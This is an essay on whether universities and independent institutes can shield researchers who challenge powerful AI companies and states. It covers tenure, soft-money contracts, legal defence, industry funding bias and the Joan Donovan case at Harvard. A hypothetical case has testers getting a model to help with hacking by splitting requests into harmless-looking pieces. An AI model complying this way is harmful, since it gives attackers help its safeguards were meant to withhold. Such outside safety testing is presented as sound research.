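# Whether universities can reliably host adversarial research on powerful AI companies and states

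## What does adversarial research need from the institution that hosts it?

Adversarial research is research whose likely findings a powerful company or state has reason to resist, and which can be published without that party's consent. Examples include outside tests of an AI developer's safety claims, studies of forced labour in a country's factories, and studies of what a social media company does about false news. The host is the organisation that employs the researchers, holds their grants and is legally responsible for their work. It may be a university or an independent institute, meaning a research organisation, usually a nonprofit, that is its own legal entity and belongs to no university, company or government. Most of what is known about how hosts behave comes from disputes between scholars and companies that took place long before anyone tested a chatbot.

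In an invented but ordinary case, an AI company advertises that its model refuses nearly every request for help with breaking into computers. Three researchers at a university centre spend four months testing the claim. They find that the model complies about a third of the time when a user splits the request into harmless-looking pieces, and they send the company a draft. The company's lawyers write to the university. They allege that the team broke the product's terms of service, call the result misleading, and ask the university to delay publication while it investigates.

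The university controls almost everything the team now needs. The researchers need jobs that will outlast the dispute, a lawyer whom somebody else pays, and money to rerun the tests, since the company will attack the first set. They may also need the university's backing to get data, because a company or regulator that shares data with outsiders will generally want to know which institution vouches for them. The university's name is also part of the reason a journalist or a minister would believe three strangers over a large company. The researchers also need the university to leave them free to publish.

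Researchers who study technology companies report shortages of most of these things. For a 2025 report, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research collected interviews, surveys and case studies from nearly 500 of them in 45 countries. According to the summary in CAAD's *Independent tech researchers are under pressure*, 85% named lack of resources as their biggest challenge, 60% struggled to get the information they needed, and nearly 70% had faced threats to their safety because of their work. AoIR's *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research*, the coalition's announcement, lists "institutional censorship" alongside legal threats and harassment. The percentages are only a rough guide to AI researchers' experience, because the respondents study many kinds of technology and people with bad experiences had more reason to answer.

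Adversarial researchers can fairly ask a host to back work whose methods and ethics meet the standards of the field, but a host does not owe every project a defence. In April 2025 Reddit's top lawyer said the company was considering legal action against University of Zurich researchers who had secretly released AI chatbots into a debate forum on the site. The university said that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the researchers had worked, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers had experimented on people without telling them, and a university could have stopped publication for that reason even without a legal threat.

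### What a university offers on paper

Universities have long protected scholars whose work causes trouble, though not consistently. *Academic Freedom* (Levy, 2026) traces universities' self-government to the 11th to 13th centuries. In the 1150s, the emperor Frederick Barbarossa granted scholars travelling to and from Bologna the right to go unmolested and untaxed. Academic freedom is the right of scholars to choose questions and publish conclusions by professional standards, without orders from administrators, funders or governments. It developed much later, in 19th-century Germany and the 20th-century United States.

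Levy finds broad agreement on that core but very little on whose right it is. Some say it belongs to universities or disciplines as corporate bodies. Others see it as a guild-like privilege of professors, a code of professional ethics for running a university, or a special kind of individual human right. If the right belongs to the university as a corporation, a president who shelves the three researchers' paper is exercising academic freedom. If it is a privilege of professors, it may not cover the researchers, since none of them is a professor. They can invoke it against their own employer only if it belongs to them as individuals or is an ethic that administrators must follow.

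In the United States, the working rules come from the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors agreed with an association of colleges. The Statement entitles teachers to "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results", provided they also do their other academic duties. A footnote extends the word "teacher" to investigators who have no teaching duties, so on paper the Statement covers a centre's research staff. But it is a professional standard, and it binds a university only if the university adopts it. The US Supreme Court tied academic freedom to the First Amendment in 1967, but that amendment restrains only governments, so it doesn't protect researchers from a private university that gives in to pressure from a company.

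Tenure, a permanent academic appointment, makes the principle enforceable. Under the Statement, probation lasts at most seven years, and after that a university may end the appointment only for adequate cause, for retirement or in a genuine financial emergency. A professor who disputes the facts gets the charges in writing, a hearing, an adviser of her choice and a full record, and both a faculty committee and the governing board should, if possible, consider the case. A university that wanted to remove her over a company's letter would have to find a charge and defend it in front of her colleagues.

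Few people have this protection. Colby's *Data Snapshot*, an AAUP analysis of federal figures, finds that about 23% of US faculty held full-time tenured posts in autumn 2023, down from about 39% in 1987. About 9% more were on probation for tenure. The remaining 68% held contingent posts, which cannot lead to tenure. Even at the leading research universities, about 51% of faculty held such posts. These figures leave out research-only staff, who do much of the work in a policy or AI centre and are likely to have even less protection.

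Times Higher Education's *UK academia risks becoming a two-tier workforce* reports that 64% of British research-only staff were on fixed-term contracts in 2024-25, while 94% of staff who both taught and did research had open-ended ones. At Oxford, 88% of research-only employees had no permanent contract, according to a trade union count reported in Research Professional News. The university cited short-term outside funding as a reason.

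That funding is soft money, meaning short-term grants and gifts that pay salaries, so a post ends when its funding runs out. Some universities, such as the University of Louisville in its *Soft Money* policy, reserve tenured and tenure-track posts for permanent "hard money" budgets. An AI policy centre funded by three-year grants therefore tends to fill up with people who are affiliated with the university but have little of its protection. The three researchers are in this position.

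### Who answers the letter

Such people often cannot lead their own projects either. Every outside grant has a principal investigator, who directs the work and answers for it to the funder and the university, and many universities let only faculty hold the role. Stanford University's *Principal Investigator Eligibility and Criteria for Exceptions* justifies this restriction on the grounds that principal investigators set the intellectual direction of the research and train graduate students. The rule is sensible up to a point, and a tenured professor who leads a project also gives her staff some of the protection she has.

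Relying on a faculty sponsor is a problem because the project then depends on one person. Stanford's policy allowed rare exceptions for other staff on six conditions. One was that the work could stop "if the sponsoring faculty member ceases to be available". Another was that the research had to serve the university's own programmes; importance and outside funding were not enough. Stanford University's *Summary of Research Policy Handbook Chapters 2.1 Changes and Clarification* (2025) describes a revision that extended the faculty rule to some internally funded projects and let department chairs alone approve certain exceptions. Under the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *PI Eligibility* (2024), research staff in a centre need a faculty sponsor and the dean's approval, and the academic dean can review and withdraw that permission at any time.

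Universities differ in whether they let non-faculty staff lead research projects. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Principal Investigator Eligibility* allows it only "in very exceptional circumstances", whereas the University of Denver's *Principal Investigator Eligibility* policy routinely includes research scientists and research associates. At North Carolina Central University, the chancellor can remove even approved investigators from the role at will. Such restrictions leave staff exposed. Harvard Kennedy School cited its rule requiring faculty leadership when it ended the project of Joan Donovan, a staff researcher and critic of Facebook, although the dean could have waived the rule, according to Semafor's *Inside Harvard’s misinformation meltdown*. Stanford let staff contracts lapse at its Internet Observatory.

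Decisions about legal defence go through a different office and are settled by more senior officials. Columbia University's *Indemnification for Faculty Members* is generous, covering legal costs, judgments and settlements for people, including research officers as well as professors, who face legal action over their university duties. If it is unclear whether someone qualifies, the general counsel, the university's chief lawyer, decides. The provost, its chief academic officer, can review a refusal, and the president makes the final decision unless the dispute goes to court. Some other universities promise less. Syracuse University's *Faculty Indemnification Policy* makes legal defence depend on conditions that the university judges "in its sole discretion", and Seton Hall University may withdraw its support if it learns new facts and ask to be repaid.

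So the official who opens the company's letter may also decide whether the researchers get a lawyer, and that official's client is the university. A general counsel may well conclude that the cheapest course is a short reply standing by the paper, but the decision is still no longer made by anyone who can judge the tests.

It has also moved towards the people researchers trust least. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* reports a late-2025 survey of 4,003 US academics, which asked whether various people at their institution spoke up for their freedom to do research. Department heads scored highest, averaging above 4 on a five-point scale. Presidents averaged 3.63 in states without laws restricting what academics may teach about race, gender and similar topics, and 3.19 in states with them; governing boards averaged 3.14 and 2.62. About 37% of respondents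 doubted that their board would advocate for them. Ithaka S+R acknowledges that this is partly because people trust the colleagues they meet. Respondents were also thinking far more about state legislatures than about technology companies. Still, a threat of costly litigation usually goes to a president or a board, whoever sends it.

At an independent institute, a letter objecting to the research goes directly to a director and a board who oversee little else and have no hospital, engineering school or alumni office to worry about. Researchers can lead projects without a professor's signature. But the institute usually has no tenure and no faculty committee to hear an appeal, and often no in-house lawyer. Everyone's salary, including the director's, may depend on temporary funding, and one long lawsuit could use up the reserves.

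### Four ways a host can fail

The institution fails most plainly when someone with authority orders the three researchers to drop the study or withhold the paper. Such an order at least leaves a record and makes someone responsible, and it openly conflicts with academic freedom, which is presumably why a careful administrator would avoid giving one.

A university can effectively block publication without forbidding it by withdrawing its support. For example, a dean may revoke a researcher's permission to lead the project, or the general counsel may decide that testing a commercial product in breach of its terms fell outside the team's duties. The researchers may still publish, but without a grant and at their own legal risk.

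If the team's contracts end in June, the university can also wait and decline to renew them. The AAUP's standards are weaker here. They say a university should give a teacher a hearing if it dismisses them in the middle of a term appointment, but when an appointment runs out, the main requirement is notice, which is a year after two or more years' service. The AAUP also recommends a complaints route for people on probation who think their academic freedom was at stake. To use it, the team members would have to show that their contracts lapsed because of the letter, when the university can truthfully say that the grant had ended.

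The last failure, self-censorship, can happen without the host making any decision about the team. Researchers censor themselves when they avoid a topic or conclusion for fear of consequences, without having been told to. A host induces this by letting them see what happened to the last group that made trouble. Writing in *AAUP Legal Update*, Veena Dubal (2026), the AAUP's general counsel, accuses the Trump administration of trying to teach academics that "the safest course is silence", and most universities of having "cowered and complied". She is writing as an advocate to AAUP members, and her claim about most universities is more a judgment than a count. In the Ithaka S+R survey, 20% of respondents said they had avoided certain research topics because of state laws or policies, and 29% said so in states with laws restricting academic speech. Computer scientists were about as likely to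 say so as social scientists, though the estimate for computer scientists is rough. The survey didn't measure fear of AI companies, but it does show that a sizeable minority of academics say they changed their research to stay out of trouble.

### Why the rate is hard to measure

A host's reliability here means the chance that it backs sound work once pressure comes. Backing the work means keeping the researchers in their posts, providing their legal defence and letting them publish. A university that has hosted critical research for thirty years without a complaint has shown nothing about its reliability, because nobody has tested it.

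The rate at which hosts stand firm is the share of cases in which someone pressed a host over sound work and the host backed its researchers. Outsiders see only the cases that become public, and the two outcomes become public at different rates. Suppose hosts backed their researchers in 80 disputes out of 100. Lawyers who refuse a demand rarely publicize it, so perhaps one in twenty of those 80 cases would become public, while half of the 20 failures would because the researchers are angry and talk to reporters. The public record would then contain four successes and ten failures, making a true rate of 80% look like 29%.

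The bias can just as easily run the other way. People whose contracts lapse have reason to keep quiet because they need references, and some sign settlements that forbid them to speak. Suppose that hosts stood firm in only 40 cases out of 100, that universities advertised a quarter of those, and that one in twenty of the 60 failures leaked. The public record would then show ten successes and three failures, a success rate of 77% instead of 40%. Nobody knows which set of proportions is closer to the truth, so a tally of famous cases can show how hosts fail but can't be used to estimate how often.

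Two further problems would remain even if every dispute were public. First, someone has to judge which work was sound, and a host that has just dropped a project has a strong incentive to say the project was unsound. Second, self-censorship removes cases before anyone can count them. A university whose staff have all learned to avoid adversarial research on AI companies will receive no complaint letters, and if one cautious paper draws a complaint, the university can get a perfect score by defending it.

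Surveys can uncover cases that were never publicized, because people can report privately what they gave up, but surveys are also incomplete. Ithaka S+R wrote to 225,663 addresses and had a response rate of 2.98%. The vendor compiled the list from instructors of record, which will have missed many research-only staff on soft money. A survey of people in university posts also cannot reach those whose contracts have lapsed.

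## Does company money change what university researchers study and find?

A company can reduce the amount of adversarial research a university produces without making a threat or complaint, by choosing which work to fund and who sees its data. Nobody at the university then has to decide whether to back a researcher, so there is no dispute for outsiders to count.

Company money might change which questions researchers ask or what answers they get, and evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other. The best evidence on whether funding changes the answers comes from medicine. Studies of AI research mostly count who took money from which companies.

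### How funding can tilt a field of honest researchers

Suppose 12 researchers, not three, test the AI company's claim that its model refuses to help with hacking. Six send single, blunt requests and find that the claim holds. The other six split up their requests, as the three did, and find that it fails. Both methods are respectable, and everyone reports what they see. Each researcher publishes two papers a year, so 12 papers a year support the company and 12 contradict it.

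The company now gives grants to the six who send blunt requests, without asking them to change anything. With more staff, they publish six papers a year each, so 36 papers a year support the claim and 12 contradict it. If labs train students in proportion to their output, nine of the next twelve researchers will learn the blunt method and three will learn the other. Once those twelve replace their teachers, the company can stop paying. Even at two papers each, 18 papers a year will support the claim and 6 will contradict it. A minister's adviser who counts them will report that three in four studies support the company.

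A company can shift a field by funding researchers whose existing views and methods suit it, without telling them what to find. Holman and Bruner (2017) call this industrial selection, and their paper *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* describes how it happened with drugs for irregular heartbeat. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs steadied the heartbeat, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies paid for the quick method. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth did not change his views, and the companies arranged for him to chair a conference on how the US regulator should evaluate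 such drugs.

In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs sharply increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps more. Many of the researchers who led the trial had themselves taken industry money, which suggests that such money doesn't simply make people dishonest.

Because the grants might have biased the cardiologists unconsciously, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers whom money could not sway. Each chose between a drug that worked 45% of the time and no treatment, which worked 50% of the time. Some used methods that made the drug look better than it was. A company paid those researchers to run more trials, and newcomers tended to copy whoever was most productive. Even modest funding made the community less likely to settle on the right answer. When everyone started with the same method, the money made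 no difference, because the company could not favor one method over another.

In the simulation, adding a public funder could make things worse. If it rewarded the most productive researchers, it gave a second grant to people whose output the company had already paid for. The simulation can't show how often this happens, but the two conditions that selection needs are both present. Universities hire and promote people largely for their output, and researchers still disagree about how to test AI models.

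### Questions, data and unpublished results

A company can also pay researchers to study something else. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) analyses company-funded research that is accurate and often good but still misleads people on important matters. For example, *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of projects sponsored by the food industry, 40% of which looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% at highly processed food. Lack of exercise does make people ill, so researchers could report that without faking results.

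*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies do the same when they support research on users' behaviour, such as studies of labels that discourage people from sharing false news, and neglect research on how the platforms themselves work. An AI company could likewise fund years of useful work on how criminals misuse chatbots in general, but none on whether its own safeguards work.

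Companies also control the data. Most social media platforms cut back researchers' automated access after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. X told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Even when a company cooperates, it sets the terms. Meta worked with academics on experiments around the 2020 US election, and two scholars with existing ties to the company led the academic side. Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the project's outside observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta also ran 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study, which the first papers did not disclose.

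The data that companies provide are sometimes flawed. Academics in an earlier Meta programme waited almost two years for a dataset, and several papers had come out before anyone noticed that it lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that Meta left them out on purpose.

AI researchers depend less on companies for some kinds of work. Anyone with an account can send requests to a chatbot, and anyone with enough computing power can run a model that its developer has released for download. But only the company has records of what its users ask and what the model answers, and it can close a researcher's account.

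Finally, a company chooses which of its own studies to publish. Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, leaked documents that included the company's internal research on how Instagram harmed teenagers' mental health. University researchers are subject to the same selection when they write papers with company staff. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) cites leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone", and infers that the company's public relations aims also influence its academic co-authors.

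Bak-Coleman and colleagues also complain of a double standard in statistics. In one study of well-being, Meta's staff accepted a benefit if chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in ten. In the election experiments, researchers found a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. That result passed the usual one-in-twenty test but failed once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. This correction is normal in a study with many outcomes, so I would not read much into the comparison.

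### How common are the ties?

The most detailed count of industry ties covers social media research. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 articles by 1,210 authors from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records for ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X that the journals' rules would require an author to declare. A tie counted if it involved funding, employment or collaboration within the past three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

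At least one author had a disclosable tie in 49% of the papers, but a reader who checked the authors' affiliations, declarations and acknowledgements could have identified a link to industry in only 20%. Among 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

The share of papers with company ties overstates how much of the field depends on company money. The most common tie was having worked with a company's employees, which was more common than funding. A paper also counts as tied if even one of its authors has a tie, and only 21% of individual authors did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years of funding and collaboration that each author had with each company, and found that the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. These authors are also the field's most prominent, and those with six or more of the papers almost always had a tie.

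The team also checked editors and reviewers, since prominent people fill these roles. About 34% of the 80 academic editors they identified had a disclosable tie at some point, as did about 30% of the 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named. The team estimated that 80% of the papers had an industry tie through an author, editor or reviewer. Authors or editors had known ties in 194 of the 295 papers, or 66%. Bak-Coleman and colleagues extrapolated the other 14 percentage points from the reviewers who chose to be named, assuming that each paper had two anonymous reviewers who had ties about as often.

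"Touched" can also mean a very weak connection. A paper by scholars with no company ties still counts toward the 80% if one of its reviewers recently wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee. But the search probably missed a lot of company funding. When the team compared public records with editors' CVs, only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in the records.

Ties also varied by topic. The team sorted the papers into five groups by the works they cited. Ties were unusually common in research on the sharing of misinformation, which included many experiments on why people pass on false headlines. They were scarce in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to show that the platform itself causes harm. A company that wanted to distract people from its product would produce this pattern. But that explanation fits less well with research on mental health,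 where ties were about as common as average even though the findings could be very damaging to a company. Researchers who study platform dynamics may also have fewer ties because they need less help from companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether ties change researchers' interests or companies pick researchers whose interests already suit them. They also didn't test whether researchers with ties reach different findings on the same topic.

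They are not neutral in this dispute. Three months earlier, the same four people had argued in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that industry was already manipulating the science, and they want journals to give independent work more weight. They also disclose that two of them belong to a University of Washington centre that has taken funding from Microsoft, one of the four companies they counted. They are withholding their dataset to avoid identifying individuals, so anyone checking their work would have to rebuild it from public records. This doesn't make the 49% wrong, but it is a reason to trust the counts more than the interpretation and to want someone else to repeat them.

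### Why AI counts range from 10% to 84%

Meta, Google and Microsoft also fund AI research, but the social media figures don't directly apply to it, and the counts for AI vary widely. Abdalla and Abdalla checked whether 267 computer science research faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever received money from any of 14 large technology companies. Of the faculty whose funding they could establish, 52% had received a grant or award directly. Including graduate fellowships, internships, consulting and other jobs raised the figure to 84%. By that broader measure, 32 of the 33 who had published on AI ethics had received money from the companies.

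These percentages leave out everyone whose record was unclear, including 118 of the 267 people for direct funding. The true share for direct funding could be anywhere from 29%, if none of those 118 had taken a grant, to 73%, if all of them had. The data are also more than five years old and come from four elite departments that companies have particular reason to court.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using a database of the funders acknowledged in each paper. It counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as "Big Tech". Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of the papers acknowledged company funding, while 51% had support from public and non-profit funders. The company-funded share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

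Both counts can be right because the faculty survey covers a whole career, including student internships, while the conference survey covers only the funding acknowledged in a single paper. A professor who accepted a Google grant in 2012 and has since written 40 papers with public funding would count as tied to a company in the faculty survey, but would add 40 papers with no company funding to the conference survey. The conference survey also misses company grants that authors forget to acknowledge, as well as free computing time, early access to a model and other help that nobody records as a grant.

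Counting papers by their authors' employers gives a figure in between. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. They found that 28% of the papers, and more than a third of those from 2024, had at least one author with a company affiliation. Company employees have no reason to thank their employer for a grant, so counting affiliations will usually give a higher number than counting acknowledgements.

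Researchers' funding over their whole careers matters most for judging whether a university can host adversarial research. A professor who once had a company grant and hopes for another may hesitate to join a project that would embarrass the company, even if the project takes no company money and lists only a public funder. Someone judging a single paper mainly needs to know who paid for it. None of these counts would include a gift to a whole university, such as the one Harvard received from Mark Zuckerberg's philanthropic organisation.

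### Does the money change the findings?

Researchers have studied this question longest in medicine. In 2017 Lundh and colleagues published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review of 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials those papers covered at more than 8,000. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would.

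Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had too little data to say anything useful about reported harms. Companies may pay mainly for trials of products that already look promising, which could raise the success rate without any bias. But this doesn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies did.

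The sponsored studies did at least as well as the rest on the usual checks for bias, and they were more often properly blinded, meaning that the people involved did not know who was getting which treatment. The problem probably lies in choices that those checks do not cover. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another of the company's own drugs, or with a different dose of the same drug, so even a flawless trial of this kind would not test whether a competitor's drug is better.

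The size of the effect varies a lot between fields. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgical research, five of which found a link between sponsorship and good results. The effect looks larger in nutrition. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's makers had paid for the study. None of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable outcome, compared with seven of the 19 others. Odds make differences look bigger than Cochrane's ratios do, but the gap is still substantial.

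The medical evidence applies best to AI evaluations that a developer pays for. As in a drug trial, the sponsor has a product, someone tests it, and the result is good or bad for sales. The evidence applies less to university research on questions such as how to regulate AI, where there is no single product and often no clear pass or fail.

For policy research, energy is a closer comparison, but the evidence is weaker. Springer Nature Communities' *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* describes a 2022 study in which Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp examined reports from 26 university energy centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. They analysed 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned energy sources, using VADER, software that scores text by its positive and negative words. Centres with heavy fossil-fuel funding wrote more positively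 about natural gas than about renewables, and were as positive about gas as the gas industry's own associations. Centres that relied less on such money were more positive about solar and hydro power than about gas. Most of these reports, like many AI policy reports, never go through a journal's peer review.

Almond is a professor at Columbia University, and one of the centres he criticised is Columbia's own. Jason Bordoff, who works there, replied with a Columbia colleague in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (Bordoff and Heal, 2025). They point out that VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas. It gave a strongly positive score to a sentence they made up about people who were happy to be rid of gas. About a third of the Columbia "sentences" were scraps of tables, page headers and similar text. VADER rated 68% of the Columbia passages positive,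 but when Bordoff and Heal asked ChatGPT about the attitude to gas in the same passages, it rated 24% positive and 65% neutral.

These faults in the tool are serious, but they don't settle the comparison between centres. Scraps of tables presumably turned up in every centre's reports, and errors that affect all centres alike are more likely to hide a difference than create one. Bordoff and Heal rescored only Columbia's passages in their response, so it doesn't show whether a better tool would remove the gap between centres.

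Bordoff and Heal's stronger objection, in *Comments on Almond et al* (2025), is to the comparison group. Columbia's centre writes about gas pipelines, Russian exports and energy markets, while many of the other centres study climate and sustainability, so the centres would write about gas differently whoever funded them. Bordoff and Heal add that the centres with less fossil-fuel money were more favourable towards oil, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that oil companies buy favourable coverage.

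Almond, Du and Papp also found that the fossil-funded centres wrote more positively when they mentioned the companies that funded them. A difference in subject matter does not obviously explain this, but acknowledgements might. VADER gave a very high score to a page on which authors thanked people for comments, so pages that thank donors would presumably score well too. The study shows that centres with fossil-fuel money wrote differently, but leaves open whether the money caused the difference.

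The AI studies described above are even more limited, counting only people, papers and citations. Bosten and Kleinberg leave to future work the question of whether authors with company affiliations present their findings differently. AI should be easier to study than energy policy, because two teams, one with company funding and one without, can test the same model in the same week. Anyone could then compare the failure rates they report, the tests they chose and how well their conclusions fit their numbers.

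### How far the defences go

Defenders of company funding say that it follows researchers' existing interests. This is often true, and it is a good answer to the charge that a particular professor has sold her opinions, but it doesn't rule out industrial selection, which works because companies fund people who already hold convenient views. The heart researchers could truthfully say that the companies had not changed their minds. Evidence that a company funds its critics as readily as its supporters, or that public money makes up the difference, would count against industrial selection.

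A better defence is that companies have data and equipment that nobody else has. Without Meta, academics could not have run experiments inside Facebook. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept this and don't want to ban collaboration. Gnewuch and Ruas also found that company-funded AI papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. This may be partly because companies pay for tools and datasets that the whole field uses. So a university that refused all company help would lose useful research. But a company has little reason to help with a study that might embarrass it, so this defence applies least to adversarial research.

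A financial tie does not prove bias, as Geoffrey Supran, a critic of the oil industry's influence on universities, says in Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia*. But he also thinks that people who receive gifts may feel they should return the favour. According to Bordoff and Heal's *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* (2025), Columbia's energy centre takes its company contributions as general gifts and decides for itself how to spend them. That makes it harder for a donor to dictate a report, though the centre still has to hope that the donor gives again.

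I think the medical evidence gives good reason to distrust a developer's own choice of test, and the social media evidence gives good reason to take seriously that companies may affect what people study. Neither justifies dismissing an AI paper because one of its authors once had a company grant. A more practical problem for a university is finding someone to judge a complaint. The four departments that Abdalla and Abdalla surveyed had only one AI ethics specialist known to have no past financial tie to any large technology company, so a dean who wanted such a person to review the three researchers' tests would have had one known candidate there.

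## Do universities drop critics of their donors and corporate partners?

In 2023 Harvard's Kennedy School of Government closed a research project led by Joan Donovan, a prominent critic of Facebook (now Meta). Less than two years earlier, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Facebook's founder and his wife, had pledged $500 million to Harvard for a centre on artificial intelligence. Donovan says that the school got rid of her to protect its donors with ties to the company. Harvard disputes this, saying that she was a staff member and that only a professor could lead a project.

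### Donovan's account

Donovan, a sociologist, joined the Kennedy School's Shorenstein Center in December 2018 from Data & Society, an independent nonprofit. Her Technology and Social Change project studied how extremists, political operatives and others manipulate the media. Her fullest account is a letter from her lawyers, Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Evidence of Meta (formerly Facebook) influencing Harvard University’s Kennedy School* (2023), which opens a 248-page filing. According to the letter, Harvard's offer included no research money, so she raised $12 million herself. She declined Facebook's offers to fund her work. In 2020 the centre promoted her to research director.

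In October 2021 Donovan obtained the internal documents that Frances Haugen had leaked from Facebook, and proposed to Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, that they be put in a searchable public archive. On 29 October Donovan discussed the documents with the Dean's Council, a group that gives the school money and advice. Its members included Elliot Schrage, Facebook's former head of communications. Donovan says he "monopolized the discussion" and kept speaking angrily until another member had to raise her voice to calm him.

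Ten days later the dean, Douglas Elmendorf, emailed Donovan questions that he said arose from the meeting. He asked how she measured misinformation and how anyone could define it without an "independent arbiter of truth". He also asked what research her public comments were based on, since someone had pointed out to him that the school's misinformation journal published very little about Facebook. Donovan recognised these as Facebook's usual arguments and concluded that the company's people were talking to the dean.

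The Chan Zuckerberg pledge became public on 7 December. From January, Donovan says, the school left her project short of staff and her grant paperwork stalled. On 24 August 2022 Elmendorf told her he was winding the project down. She could not start new projects, raise money or hire anyone except to replace people who left. By her account, he said he could have ignored a smaller team but she had become "too prominent". She says he also told her she had no academic freedom because she was staff. Four days before he told her this, he had been a guest at the wedding of Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's former chief operating officer, whom he had advised when she was a student.

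Donovan tried to move the project to the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard Law School, with a tenured professor as principal investigator. The plan failed after the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson* reported in February 2023 that the Kennedy School's dean was forcing her out. According to Donovan, the center's executive director said she lacked the "political capital" to take in someone the dean had "targeted". The Kennedy School had set June 2024 as the project's end date but closed it on 31 August 2023. Donovan became an assistant professor at Boston University the next day.

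### Harvard's answer

The school says its policy requires a faculty member to lead every research project, and that it looked for one but, according to Quartz, could not find anyone "who had time and interest to lead the project". It also says it did not fire Donovan, that it offered her a part-time teaching post, and that most of her team stayed at Harvard in other jobs. In WBUR's *Joan Donovan files whistleblower complaint against Harvard* (2023), a spokesman called her account "full of inaccuracies and baseless insinuations". The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative denied any involvement, according to *Joan Donovan*, a copy of her Wikipedia entry on Kris Yotam's wiki.

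Montgomery's *Crimson* article on the filing, *Misinformation Expert Joan Donovan Calls for Investigation Into HKS*, reports that none of the $500 million went to the Kennedy School. Sweeney told the newspaper that she had led the archive from the start and that Meta had no influence over it. A few weeks before the public launch, her team let Meta suggest redactions for security and privacy, then decided which to accept.

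Donovan replies that nobody told her about the faculty rule when Harvard hired her, and that the school routinely made exceptions. The project also had a professor, Sweeney, as co-principal investigator for at least part of the time it ran.

The school could cite the rule to close the project, but the rule doesn't explain why it acted in 2022, after letting Donovan run the project for almost four years and promoting her. Some possible reasons have nothing to do with Facebook. In the summer of 2022, Donovan quarrelled with Nancy Gibbs, the centre's director, about a $5 million gift. By Donovan's account, Gibbs accused her of building a centre inside the centre and of asking several foundations to pay for the same work. Donovan answered that foundations like to share the cost of a large project. In February 2023, according to Columbia Journalism Review, unnamed sources told the *Crimson* that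 Donovan was leaving because she and her work attracted too much attention. Semafor reported the same month that her fame made the Kennedy School uncomfortable.

A school may well want to get rid of an employee who is more famous than its professors and argues with her managers about money. But if her prominence was the reason, that is bad for adversarial research even if no donor influenced the decision, because such research usually has to attract attention to have any effect.

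### What the recording showed

In June 2024 the *Chronicle of Higher Education* published "The Distortions of Joan Donovan", an investigation by Stephanie Lee. Hot Air's *Leading misinformation expert accused of misinformation* (2024), a hostile commentary on a conservative blog, quotes the investigation at length. The Kennedy School had given Lee a recording of the Dean's Council meeting. On the recording, Schrage says he disagrees with much of the analysis but that this is "not the topic here". He asks Donovan how she defines misinformation, whether anyone should punish television networks for reporting it, and whether Facebook should have to remove a news outlet that the Philippine government considers false. He speaks for three minutes, Donovan answers without interruption for five and a half, and he doesn't speak again.

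Donovan's lawyer suggested that someone might have edited the video, but there is no evidence of that. Lee also reported that Laura Manley, the centre's executive director, denied Donovan's claim that Manley had tried to turn an employee against Donovan. Sweeney had already told the *Crimson* that the filing was full of "inaccuracies and falsehoods". Donovan told Lee that she stood by the filing and had made nothing up.

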